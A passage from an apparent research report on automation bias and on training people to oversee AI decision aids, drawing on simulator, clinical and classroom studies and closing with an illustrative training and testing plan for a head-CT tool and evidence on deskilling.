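Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report the same experiment and an earlier one. They expected that correct recommendations would make people check less and less, as in Parasuraman and Manzey's model of complacency, and that a failure would have a stronger effect, making people check more.

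On this theory, students should have become more careless after a longer run of correct diagnoses, but the results did not show this. Of those without an early failure, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after twenty. The difference could easily be chance. Two hours may be too short for carelessness to develop, especially among people who know they are in a study.

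The share of students who followed wrong advice ranged from about 20% to 75% across the Berlin experiments. Reichenbach and colleagues had selected students who could already diagnose the faults themselves, which may partly explain their low rates. The absolute figures are therefore a poor guide to how often operators elsewhere would make the same error. Comparing people with and without experience of a failure is more informative, because both groups faced the same task within each experiment.

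### Why people look at the evidence and still follow the aid

Most students who followed the wrong diagnosis in the 2008 experiment had not looked up all the readings that would have exposed it. They had also checked fewer of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, an average of 49% compared with 89% for those who caught the error. But about a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had checked all the readings they needed to catch it.

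This was even more common in the first experiment that Manzey and colleagues report. Eighteen of the 56 participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had looked up every necessary reading. These 11 might have noticed the contradiction and decided that the aid was more likely to be right than they were, or they might not have taken in the readings.

Students who caught the wrong diagnosis spent much longer on each reading than when the aid was right, presumably because they noticed that something didn't fit. Those who missed it spent no longer than before, which suggests inattention. Manzey and colleagues think it unlikely that these students misunderstood the contradictory readings, because the readings were unambiguous and the students were well trained. They describe a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people continue their routine checks but stop paying attention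 to the results.

In the later experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation immediately after the decision and asked students what they had seen. Reichenbach and colleagues sorted the 11 who had followed the wrong diagnosis by their answers and their logged clicks:

| What happened | Students |
|---|---|
| Did not look up all the necessary readings | 6 |
| Looked up all of them but could not correctly report what they showed | 4 |
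| Correctly reported the contradictory readings but followed the aid anyway | 1 |

Three of the four students who misreported the readings said the nitrogen flow was normal, although the display had shown it was much lower. The one student who knew about the contradiction could not give a clear reason for following the aid. Among the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked, so poor memory is unlikely to explain the other group's answers.

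The numbers are very small, but they suggest that people seldom knowingly reject good evidence in favour of a machine. They also show the limits of a checking habit. An organisation can confirm from a log that an overseer opened every file or ticked every box, but not that the overseer thought about what they saw. Training that only rehearses the steps could even encourage checking without thinking. Trainers might do better to have trainees state what each reading implies before they accept the diagnosis, and sometimes to include a reading that contradicts it.

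### What briefings did for students and pilots

Aviation researchers had already tested whether a better briefing would be enough. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes several experiments with students, most of which included no training with automation failures. The students used a joystick to track a moving target while also watching gauges and a map. An automated aid announced when something needed a response, but it sometimes missed an event or gave a wrong instruction. The students knew that the gauges and map were always accurate.

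In one of these experiments, 80 students worked either with or without the aid, which failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid still improved overall performance, because it announced the other 94 events. Students who used the aid estimated, on average, that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, so too high an opinion of it does not explain the misses. They knew that it sometimes failed, but did not watch closely enough to make up for it.

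Skitka then tested three briefings on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. One briefing said they *could* check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and another said they *must*. The third also told them to check, but explained that people tend to rely too much on such aids, described omission and commission errors, and said how to avoid them. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

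| Briefing | Average number of wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Students could check | 3.84 |
| Students must check | 3.31 |
| Explanation of the two errors, with an instruction to check | 2.59 |

Only the explanation, not the prompt or a second crew member, made a statistically reliable difference. It reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the ordinary briefing, although students still followed more than two of the six wrong instructions. It had no effect on omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also report in their journal article on the study that the training reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

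The explanation may have helped with wrong instructions because each instruction reminded students of it. When the aid failed to announce an event, nothing on the screen reminded them to look, and they were still occupied with the joystick task. In the Berlin studies, practice with missed alarms did increase checking during quiet periods. The two sets of studies used different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. It fits the idea that an explanation can help people respond to a doubtful message, but that they need a habit of watching when there is no message.

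Skitka's students also met repeated failures during the session, and those with the ordinary briefing still followed most of the wrong instructions. This seems to contradict the Berlin results, but the students may not have known that the aid had failed. If they didn't respond to a gauge that went out of range, it returned to a safe value after ten seconds, and nothing showed that they had missed it. In Berlin, the experimenter gave feedback during training, and in the test a neglected fault sent the cabin out of its safe range. Exposure to failures probably teaches people only when they find out that they have missed something.

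Professional experience does not seem to replace this kind of training. Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu (2012) review research on pilots for the US aviation authorities in *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making*. In one study they describe, professional pilots with more experience showed more automation bias, whereas experience protected radiologists who read mammograms. This may be because radiologists gain experience by reading images themselves, while much of an airline pilot's experience comes from flights on which the automation worked.

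Mosier and colleagues conclude that warning people about biases is not enough, but that training that gives people feedback on their decisions has had some success. In one approach they describe, trainers show people evidence of their own predictable errors, explain the bias behind them and have them practise a different way of deciding.

Holding people accountable for their decisions can also encourage checking. In one experiment that Mosier and colleagues review, students who felt accountable for accuracy or overall performance checked more and made fewer omission and commission errors, without responding more slowly. Telling professional pilots that they would have to justify their use of the automation in an interview made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer omission errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. An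 organisation therefore cannot assume that overseers will feel accountable because it tells them they will be held responsible.

### The dispute over whether training prevents automation bias

Parasuraman and Manzey wrote in their 2010 review that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". In the same year Manzey, who also worked on the Berlin experiments, wrote with Reichenbach and Onnasch that direct experience of failures may be an effective countermeasure. The two statements are compatible if "prevented" means eliminated. After training, 18.2% of students still failed to notice a missed alarm, and two of the 44 who had experienced an early failure followed the next wrong diagnosis. Students given the most effective of Skitka's briefings still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

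But the sentence is misleading for an organisation that is deciding whether to pay for training and needs to know how far it reduces errors. The sentence is largely right about instructions. An order to verify did not reliably reduce errors in Skitka's study, and most of the Berlin students who had only heard a warning failed to notice the first missed alarm. It is too pessimistic, though, about failure-exposure training, which greatly reduced the particular errors that the students had practised catching.

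The Berlin results may not contradict the review, because the training may have reduced something other than bias. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis in the later experiment, only one clearly gave the aid too much weight against other evidence. Most of the others had not looked at the evidence or had not taken it in, which resembles complacency. The experiments therefore cannot show that practice helps people who understand the evidence on both sides but still prefer the machine's answer. This limit matters for AI systems that give persuasive reasons, because the readings in the Berlin simulation clearly contradicted the aid and anyone who paid attention could see that it was wrong.

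### Small samples, short delays and distrust

The best-known Berlin result is also one of the least precise. The percentages for the first missed alarm correspond to 8 of 10 students without experience of missed alarms and 2 of 11 with it. With so few people, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94% in the first group and from 5% to 48% in the second. The experience probably helps, but its benefit could be much smaller in a larger group. The later experiment had more students, but its main result still depends on a difference between nine people and two.

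The participants were also students in a laboratory, whose mistakes could not harm a patient or passenger. Trained operators might check more because the stakes are real, or less because they have years of experience with a system that works.

None of these experiments shows how long the benefit lasts. Bahner and colleagues tested students in the same session as their training. Reichenbach and colleagues found that checking held up after an early failure, but they tracked it for only two hours. A hospital that trains its radiologists in January needs them to catch an error in June, perhaps after thousands of correct outputs. The aid in the 2008 experiment also missed two of ten faults in training, a far higher failure rate than most overseers will see at work, so the habit of checking had little time to fade before the next failure.

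Frequent failures in training could also make people trust a good system too little. In the Berlin experiment, trust fell sharply after a single failure and recovered slowly. The two Berlin papers on failure experience do not report how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so they show how training affected the hit rate but not the false-alarm rate. If an AI errs in 20 of 1,000 cases and training raises the reviewer's hit rate from 45% to 75%, the reviewer catches six more errors. But if the training also leads the reviewer to wrongly override seven more of the 980 correct outputs, an increase of only 0.7 percentage points, the total number of errors rises.

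Trainers can guard against this by mixing failures with many correct outputs and giving feedback on both, so trainees also learn when they have rejected a good answer. A short course may have to include failures more often than the system produces them, or trainees would see almost none. In that case, trainers should tell trainees the real failure rate and finish with a longer run in which failures are as rare as they will be at work.

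## Training people to oversee current AI systems

The students in the Berlin experiments could catch a wrong diagnosis because the gauges plainly contradicted it. People who oversee current AI systems often have no such check. Many courses for them teach general AI literacy, which covers what AI systems can do, how they fail and how to evaluate their output. These courses can change how people use AI, but there is little evidence that they help people catch wrong answers. Teaching people where a particular system fails looks more promising, although few experiments have tested this.

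### Why AI is harder to learn than older automation

A language model writes its wrong answers as fluently as its right ones. *The Verification Gap* (2026), a survey of medical trainees and professionals in Pakistan, gives the example of invented references, which list a plausible title, authors and journal for a publication that doesn't exist. An overseer therefore has to look up each reference. Ibrahim and colleagues add that users often don't know how a model's output can be flawed. For example, a model's explanation of its answer may not reflect how it reached that answer.

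AI systems are also uneven, failing at some tasks that people find easy and succeeding at others that people find hard. Researchers call this the "jagged frontier". In an experiment by Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, then bid for the chance to use it on new ones. A correct diagram earned them $0.50. People who had seen one error in ten bid $0.27 on average, and those who had seen five bid $0.21. If the tool kept succeeding at the rates they had seen, a chance to use it would be worth about $0.45 to the first group and $0.25 to the second. Their bids therefore moved in the right direction, but by much less than the tool's record would justify. (Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so some may have doubted themselves as well.)

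It made no significant difference whether the errors were on simple or complex diagrams. People lowered their general opinion of the tool, which helps an overseer much less than knowing which tasks the tool gets wrong.

Unlike the reading on a pressure gauge, a chatbot's answer depends on what the user has told it, and the chatbot may agree with a user's mistake, a tendency known as sycophancy. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) reports a study in which 60 people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. Users' errors carried over into the assistant's answers, which made both its advice and the final rankings worse. Training in how to write prompts (the instructions a user gives the model) reduced direct copying of wrong rankings, but users' errors still influenced the advice. Someone who wants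 a second opinion from a chatbot should therefore ask for it before revealing their own.

Updates to an AI system can make what people have learned about it outdated, so a course on one version's typical mistakes may be teaching the wrong ones a year later.

### Errors that trained doctors still miss

The best evidence on trained professionals comes from a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025). All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half of the physicians and planted errors in three of the six for the other half.

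Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations included errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other group.

These averages include the three cases where both groups received good advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the second group would have averaged about 62% on the cases with planted errors, 23 points lower than the first. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The effect on those who read the wrong advice was therefore probably larger.

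The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because every physician had taken it. It measures the harm that remains after training. It also compares bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice. Physicians in the second group saw misleading suggestions and also lost the help that correct ones would have given them, and the trial cannot separate these effects.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* has the same limit. Warning signals improved physicians' scores, but all the physicians had received AI training.

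### A second trial with no untrained group

A related trial from Lahore, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, reports that physicians with access to a language model scored 71.4% on diagnostic reasoning, while those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. Both groups took about the same time over each case. The abstract concludes that there is a critical need for AI education, but this comparison measures the effect of access to a model and does not by itself show that training works.

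But the researchers trained all the physicians before randomly assigning access to the model. The trial's registration, Akhtar (2025), *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, specified at least ten hours of training for everyone, and LUMS, the Lahore university where the study's lead researcher works, reports that they received 20. The gain of nearly 30 points therefore came from giving trained physicians access to the model, and the trial doesn't show how much untrained physicians would have gained.

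Factors other than the training may explain the contrast with the GPT-4 trial mentioned earlier, Goh and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), in which access to the model made little difference. The American physicians in that trial scored 74% without the model, so they had much less room to improve than the Pakistani physicians. The cases and the versions of the model may also have affected the results. Goh and colleagues suggested poor prompting as one reason for the lack of benefit, but as Sánchez points out, they did not test it.

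Even after 20 hours of training, the Pakistani physicians scored 11.5 points lower than the model alone. They did better than the model in 31% of cases. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the study, said these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the model seemed to have missed. A course could teach physicians to look for those signs in every case, since that is where their judgement adds most.

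### Trained and untrained users compared

A few trials, mostly in schools, do include people without training. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned final-year school students either to a control group or to read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong recommendations 52.1% of the time, and reading the text did not significantly reduce this. It did make students ignore more of the correct recommendations, according to the University of Warwick's summary of the experiment. The text therefore probably did more harm than good.

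Appeals for caution have had similar results. In experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, people classified images with AI advice that became worse over time. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a summary from TRR 318, the German research centre where Peters and Scharlau work.

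A longer workshop with practical exercises did better. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. Of these, 76 attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, where they practised predicting whether a prompt would produce a good answer, checking the answer and revising the prompt. Two days later, they and the 40 pupils who had not attended worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but the pupils were not told that half of these prompts left out important information.

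| Result | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used the suggested prompt when it was incomplete | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Used the suggested prompt when it was complete | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The difference in follow-up questions was large, and workshop pupils did not reject significantly more of the complete prompts. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately, but the gain in the final score was small. Clerc and colleagues assigned pupils by class, not at random, so the workshop group may have been better at science to begin with. The researchers also had to exclude 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. The workshop did not cover checking facts against outside sources, which overseers often have to do.

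The contrast with Puppart and Aru's text suggests that practice matters more than information, as it did in the Berlin experiments. This conclusion is tentative because the two studies tested different skills. Noticing that a question lacks detail may be easier than noticing that a confident answer to a maths puzzle is wrong.

Some teaching does seem to make people more cautious where caution is needed. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues showed Australian adults either a short animation or a set of images. Both reduced people's intention to ask ChatGPT higher-risk health questions without changing their intention to ask lower-risk ones. The trial did not measure whether their behaviour changed.

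### Literacy and overconfidence

People who know more about AI may overestimate how well they use it. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study from Aalto University in Finland of people working with ChatGPT. The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of the least skilled people to overestimate themselves most. That pattern disappeared in the study, where everyone overestimated their performance and those with higher AI literacy did so more.

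This association between literacy and overconfidence doesn't show that a course would cause overconfidence. Confident people may be keener to learn about AI, or may rate their own literacy more highly. Using AI can also raise confidence without any course. In a 2026 experiment reported in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, people answered questions with help from a model chosen because it usually got them wrong. They were right 9% of the time, compared with 27% for people without AI, but were about twice as confident. Paying them for correct answers raised their accuracy only to 16%.

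An organisation should not judge a course by how competent people feel afterwards. In the French study, pupils' ratings of their own AI knowledge and attitudes predicted neither how they used the chatbot nor their scores. Higher scores on an AI literacy scale may also not mean that people have the skill an overseer needs. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants learned about language models by acting out how developers train one. They scored higher than a control group on the whole scale (55.2 against 51.4), but not on its two items about persuasion by AI.

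### Lessons on where a particular system fails

General courses teach that AI makes mistakes, but overseers also need to know where the system they oversee makes them. Training that introduces people to a specific system before they start using it is often called onboarding. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to generate onboarding lessons automatically.

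They first collected cases that people had judged with and without the AI. An algorithm then searched for groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI when they shouldn't have, or ignored it when it would have helped. A language model described each group in words, such as clear, uncongested highways at night. Each group became a short lesson:

1. The trainee judges one case from the group, with the AI's answer on screen.
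2. The trainee learns whether they were right and whether the AI was right.
3. The trainee sees a description of the whole group, how well people and the AI do on it, further examples, and advice on whether to use the AI's answer.

Afterwards, trainees repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tested this with online workers who had to decide whether blurred road images contained a traffic light. The AI alone was right on 79.0% of the images, and people alone on 78.5%. People using the AI scored 77.2% without the lessons and 82.6% if they had taken them.

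All the participants, including those who took no lessons, had read a summary of the AI that gave its accuracy overall and on various kinds of image. For example, it was 90% accurate on images with more than five traffic lights and 62% accurate on those with one to four. The 5.4-point difference therefore shows what the lessons added to written information about the system's strengths and weaknesses.

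People who took the lessons also chose the AI's answer for 25.5% of images, compared with 16.5% among the others. They may have gained partly by accepting good advice that the others ignored. A course on the dangers of AI would probably not produce that benefit.

The method did not help with a second task, in which people answered multiple-choice questions with GPT-3.5. They scored 74.4% with the lessons and 75.0% without. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the lessons had little to add because the model was much better than people at this task and often indicated when its answers were uncertain. Its errors may also not have fallen into groups that people could easily recognise. Lessons of this kind depend on trainees being able to see a pattern in a case before they know the answer.

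People may read a description of the pattern without understanding it. In the group's earlier study, participants had to describe for themselves where the AI did well or badly, and only half did so accurately. That half performed significantly better, so trainers should check that trainees can predict where a system will fail before moving on.

### Practice with cases and feedback

Overseers who know where a system fails must still recognise each failure when it happens. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, along with a practice case. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and then ranked them again.

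The rankings became more accurate for 65 students and less accurate for 26. Students who had been least accurate at first improved the most. Students whose accuracy changed, for better or worse, reported being more influenced by the AI than those whose accuracy stayed the same. They could tell that the AI had changed their minds, but apparently not whether this had helped. Like Skitka's students, they probably needed feedback to learn from their mistakes.

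Hayden and colleagues recommend following such a case with a teacher-led discussion. Students still made these errors after the lecture, but the exercise had no comparison group without the lecture, so it cannot show whether the lecture reduced the errors.

Overseers also need to be good at the underlying task. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of breast scans with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk. When the estimate was wrong, the share of cases in which junior residents chose the right management fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. Among senior residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, the share barely changed (90.7% and 89.3%).

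The rotation may have protected them, but so may their extra years of general training. The cases were also text rather than images, and the most experienced radiologists in the earlier mammography experiment were much less resistant to wrong advice. Even so, a course on language models won't teach a resident to recognise a suspicious finding.

These kinds of training differ in their benefits and in the resources they require. General literacy training requires few resources and is useful with many tools, and much of it stays relevant after an update. Lessons on a system's weak points can be written only after someone has found those weak points, and they may need rewriting after each update. Practice with seeded errors requires a collection of cases with known answers and takes the most staff time. An organisation could reasonably give everyone a short literacy course and keep the other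 two for people whose job is to catch errors.

### A training plan for the head-CT tool

The following plan shows how a hospital might combine these methods for the head-CT tool. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has tested the plan as a whole. It assumes that 2% of the tool's outputs are wrong and that a scan takes three minutes to read.

The hospital first runs the tool on old scans with confirmed diagnoses to find out where it fails on local patients. The training then covers the four *types of error* already mentioned:

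- **Missed bleeds**, including small ones near the skull and ones on blurred scans.
- **False marks**, such as a harmless calcification that the tool marks as blood.
- **Worklist errors**, in which the tool puts an urgent scan too low. Trainees work through a simulated queue and have ten minutes to move the scan up.
- **Errors in the draft report**, such as a bleed on the wrong side of the head or a claim that nothing has changed since an earlier scan.

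Each type has its own practice cases. Trainees should also see difficult cases that the tool gets right, such as a faint bleed it flags. Otherwise they could do well in training by rejecting anything that looks odd.

| Stage | Scans | Wrong outputs | Feedback | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons on the tool's strengths and weaknesses | 8, plus repeats | 6 | After each scan | 1 hour |
| Practice | 120 | 24 (6 of each type) | After each scan | 6 hours |
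| Run with rare errors | 100 | 2 | At the end | 5 hours |
| Test | 240 | 40 (10 of each type) | At the end | 12 hours |

The lessons follow Mozannar and colleagues' three steps. Six cover types of scan that the tool reads poorly, and two cover types that it reads better than most radiologists. In the practice stage, one in five of the tool's outputs is wrong. The *case mix* then becomes closer to that of real work, and trainers tell trainees the tool's real error rate before the run of cases in which errors are rare.

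During practice, trainees record their own reading of half the scans before seeing the tool's output. For the other half, and in the test, they see the output straight away, as they do at work. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion first. Trainers can also use the independent readings to tell whether an error came from the tool's influence or from a lack of skill.

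Trainees also name the finding that made them accept or reject each output. The feedback gives the confirmed diagnosis and shows two or three similar scans. It covers both correct outputs the trainee rejected and errors the trainee missed.

To meet the *pass criterion*, a radiologist must:

- catch and properly correct at least 32 of the 40 errors, including at least seven of each type;
- wrongly override no more than two of the 200 correct outputs, neither of which may be a true warning of a bleed.

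If radiologists performed at this level at work, catching 80% of errors and overriding 1% of correct outputs, they would reduce the tool's 20 errors in 1,000 cases to about 14. They would miss four of the tool's errors and add about ten by overriding correct outputs.

The test is long because a short one can't separate good overseers from mediocre ones. A radiologist who catches 90% of errors of every type would meet the first requirement about 94% of the time, whereas one who catches 70% would meet it at most 11% of the time. If the test had only ten errors and a pass mark of eight, the weaker radiologist would pass 38% of the time. Good radiologists are more likely to fail the second requirement. Someone who wrongly overrides 0.5% of correct outputs would exceed the limit of two about 8% of the time by chance, so anyone who narrowly fails should be able to try again with new scans.

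People miss more errors when errors are rare, so someone who passes the test may do worse at work. The run with rare errors gives a better estimate of performance at work, but only for the department as a whole. For example, if 20 radiologists are each shown two errors and together catch 32 of the 40, their average hit rate is probably between 65% and 90%.

The follow-up to a failed test should depend on the errors the radiologist made. A radiologist who mainly fails to catch the tool's false marks needs more practice with those, and one who also misreads scans without the tool needs clinical teaching. If most of the department fails on the same type of case, the hospital should stop relying on training to fix the problem. It could instead set the tool to withhold its output on such scans, or send them to a second reader.

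Radiologists take a *repeat test* with new scans after three months. The three-month interval is a guess, because Clerc and colleagues tested pupils only two days after the workshop, and Mozannar and colleagues tested people in the same session as the lessons. The hospital can lengthen the interval if nearly everyone still passes, or shorten it if scores have dropped. After an update to the AI system, the hospital runs the new version on its collection of old scans. If the new version makes different errors, trainers rewrite the lessons and radiologists repeat the test without waiting for the three months to pass.

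The whole course takes about 24 hours, only slightly longer than the one the Pakistani physicians took. To find out whether it is worth the time, the hospital could train a randomly chosen half of its radiologists first, then give everyone the test before training the rest. This would provide the comparison with untrained colleagues that both Lahore trials lacked. With 20 radiologists, each half would be tested on 400 seeded errors and 2,000 correct outputs.

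## How overseers' skills fade with use and how to maintain them

A radiologist who passes a test on overseeing an AI tool may oversee it less well months later. Working with the tool can weaken the radiologist's ability to read scans without it (deskilling). A long run of correct outputs also gives the radiologist less reason to check the next one. When the vendor updates the tool, its typical errors can change, and the radiologist's knowledge of it becomes out of date. Researchers have studied deskilling the most, with mixed results, and have little direct evidence on how updates affect oversight.

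### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airline pilots have supervised automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The researchers varied the automation from fully automatic flight to manual control with only raw instrument data, and recorded significant deviations from the correct speed, altitude or course.

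The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as recognising a failed instrument or keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display (Werfelman, 2015, *Use It or Lose It*). Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these cognitive tasks.

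This partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected fine manual control to fade as well. It is still a concern for people who oversee AI, because their work depends much more on the skills that gave the pilots trouble. However, Casner and colleagues tested the pilots only once, so they could not show that the weaker skills had declined.

Accidents are harder to interpret. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* gives the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 as an example of skill degradation. The automation handed control to the crew after faulty airspeed readings, and the aircraft stalled. But the contributing cause it quotes from the accident report is that the crew had no training in manual handling at high altitude. Pilots can't lose a skill they never learned, so the crash supports better initial training at least as much as it supports refresher courses.

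### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence of deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the live video. Four Polish centres introduced such a tool in late 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced and in the three months after.

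The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 after. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained statistically significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

The study was observational, and other things changed besides the use of AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, so the endoscopists may have hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the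 bowel while withdrawing the scope, which can strongly affect detection. The fall was also largest at the two centres with the highest initial rates, which could partly be regression to the mean.

The endoscopists' results with AI complicate this explanation. When they used it in the second period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the 28.4% they had achieved earlier without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overestimated the benefit of AI because unaided performance had declined. Alternatively, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

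A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
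| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The experienced endoscopists' result is still compatible with a fall to about 23%. The inexperienced group gained well over a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could hide a loss of skill. Three of the seven in that group also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

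The two studies may not conflict. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, since the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. The Norwegian trial also excluded polyps under 5 mm, so it could not have detected a decline limited to those. Finally, the AI did not measurably help the experienced Norwegians, so they may never have relied on it much.

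A temporary decline would be more like a loss of effort than of skill. The Polish endoscopists had 27.6 years of experience on average and are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. Particle.news' *Study Finds Brief AI Assistance Lifts Performance Then Undercuts Persistence* describes a similar effect over a much shorter time. About 1,222 people worked on fractions or reading comprehension, some with a chatbot. When the chatbot was suddenly unavailable, those who had used it skipped more questions and got fewer right than people who had never had it, though they are very unlikely to have forgotten how fractions work in that time.

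The remedy depends on the cause, since doctors who have stopped looking carefully need feedback on what they miss more than they need lessons. For now, Sánchez treats the Polish result as an early signal from a single study. That seems right given the Norwegian findings.

### Checking less as the system keeps succeeding

Overseers can also keep their skills but use them less. The flight-simulator experiments showed this within a session, and research on AI suggests that the form of assistance matters over longer periods. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) summarises its author's own research comparing direct answers with assistance that supports people's own deliberation. Direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time, which made people less able to detect even obvious errors when the system later gave wrong guidance.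 The summary gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it supports only the direction of the effect.

The MIT Media Lab found a similar pattern in a study of 67 people. In three sessions over four weeks, they judged whether news items were true, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. The chatbot helped at the time, but people did not necessarily get better at judging news on their own, and some got worse the more they used it. According to MIT News' *Consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, people later did better alone if the chatbot had asked guided questions, although this slowed them down at first. A head-CT tool like this might ask the radiologist what evidence there is against a bleed before showing its own answer.

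*Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses a mathematical model to predict how much a sensible worker would check as AI improves. Each extra minute of checking finds fewer of the remaining defects, so the worker stops when the expected benefit no longer justifies another minute. In the model, this happens when the chance of a remaining defect falls to a fixed threshold, however often the AI errs. So if the worker knows the AI's true error rate, a better AI saves time but does not improve the final work. With a threshold of 0.1%, for example, the worker lets through defects in 0.1% of drafts whether the AI errs in 2% or 0.5% of them.

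The result is different if the worker believes the AI errs a tenth as often as it does. If the AI errs in 2% of drafts, this worker stops checking too early and lets through 1%. If it errs in 0.5%, the worker believes the rate is 0.05%, sees no point in checking and lets all the defects through. These figures are predictions that assume workers weigh trade-offs accurately. They show how a worker could reasonably stop checking because of one mistaken belief, which a long run without visible errors would encourage.

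Managers may find it hard to correct this with pay or supervision. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's argument that motivating people to oversee AI becomes more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. Managers usually find out that an overseer is skipping checks only when the AI fails, which is rare if the AI is reliable.

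### When an update makes experience misleading

The most direct evidence on updates is the 2019 experiment by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, in which updating an AI to a more accurate version could make its users perform worse. The colonoscopy studies add little evidence on this, because the Norwegian trial used one version of the software throughout and the Polish study lasted only six months.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a radiologist catches 80% of the head-CT tool's errors on blurred scans but only 20% of the small bleeds it misses near the skull. If an update makes the blurred-scan errors rarer and the missed bleeds more common, the radiologist will catch a smaller share of these errors overall.

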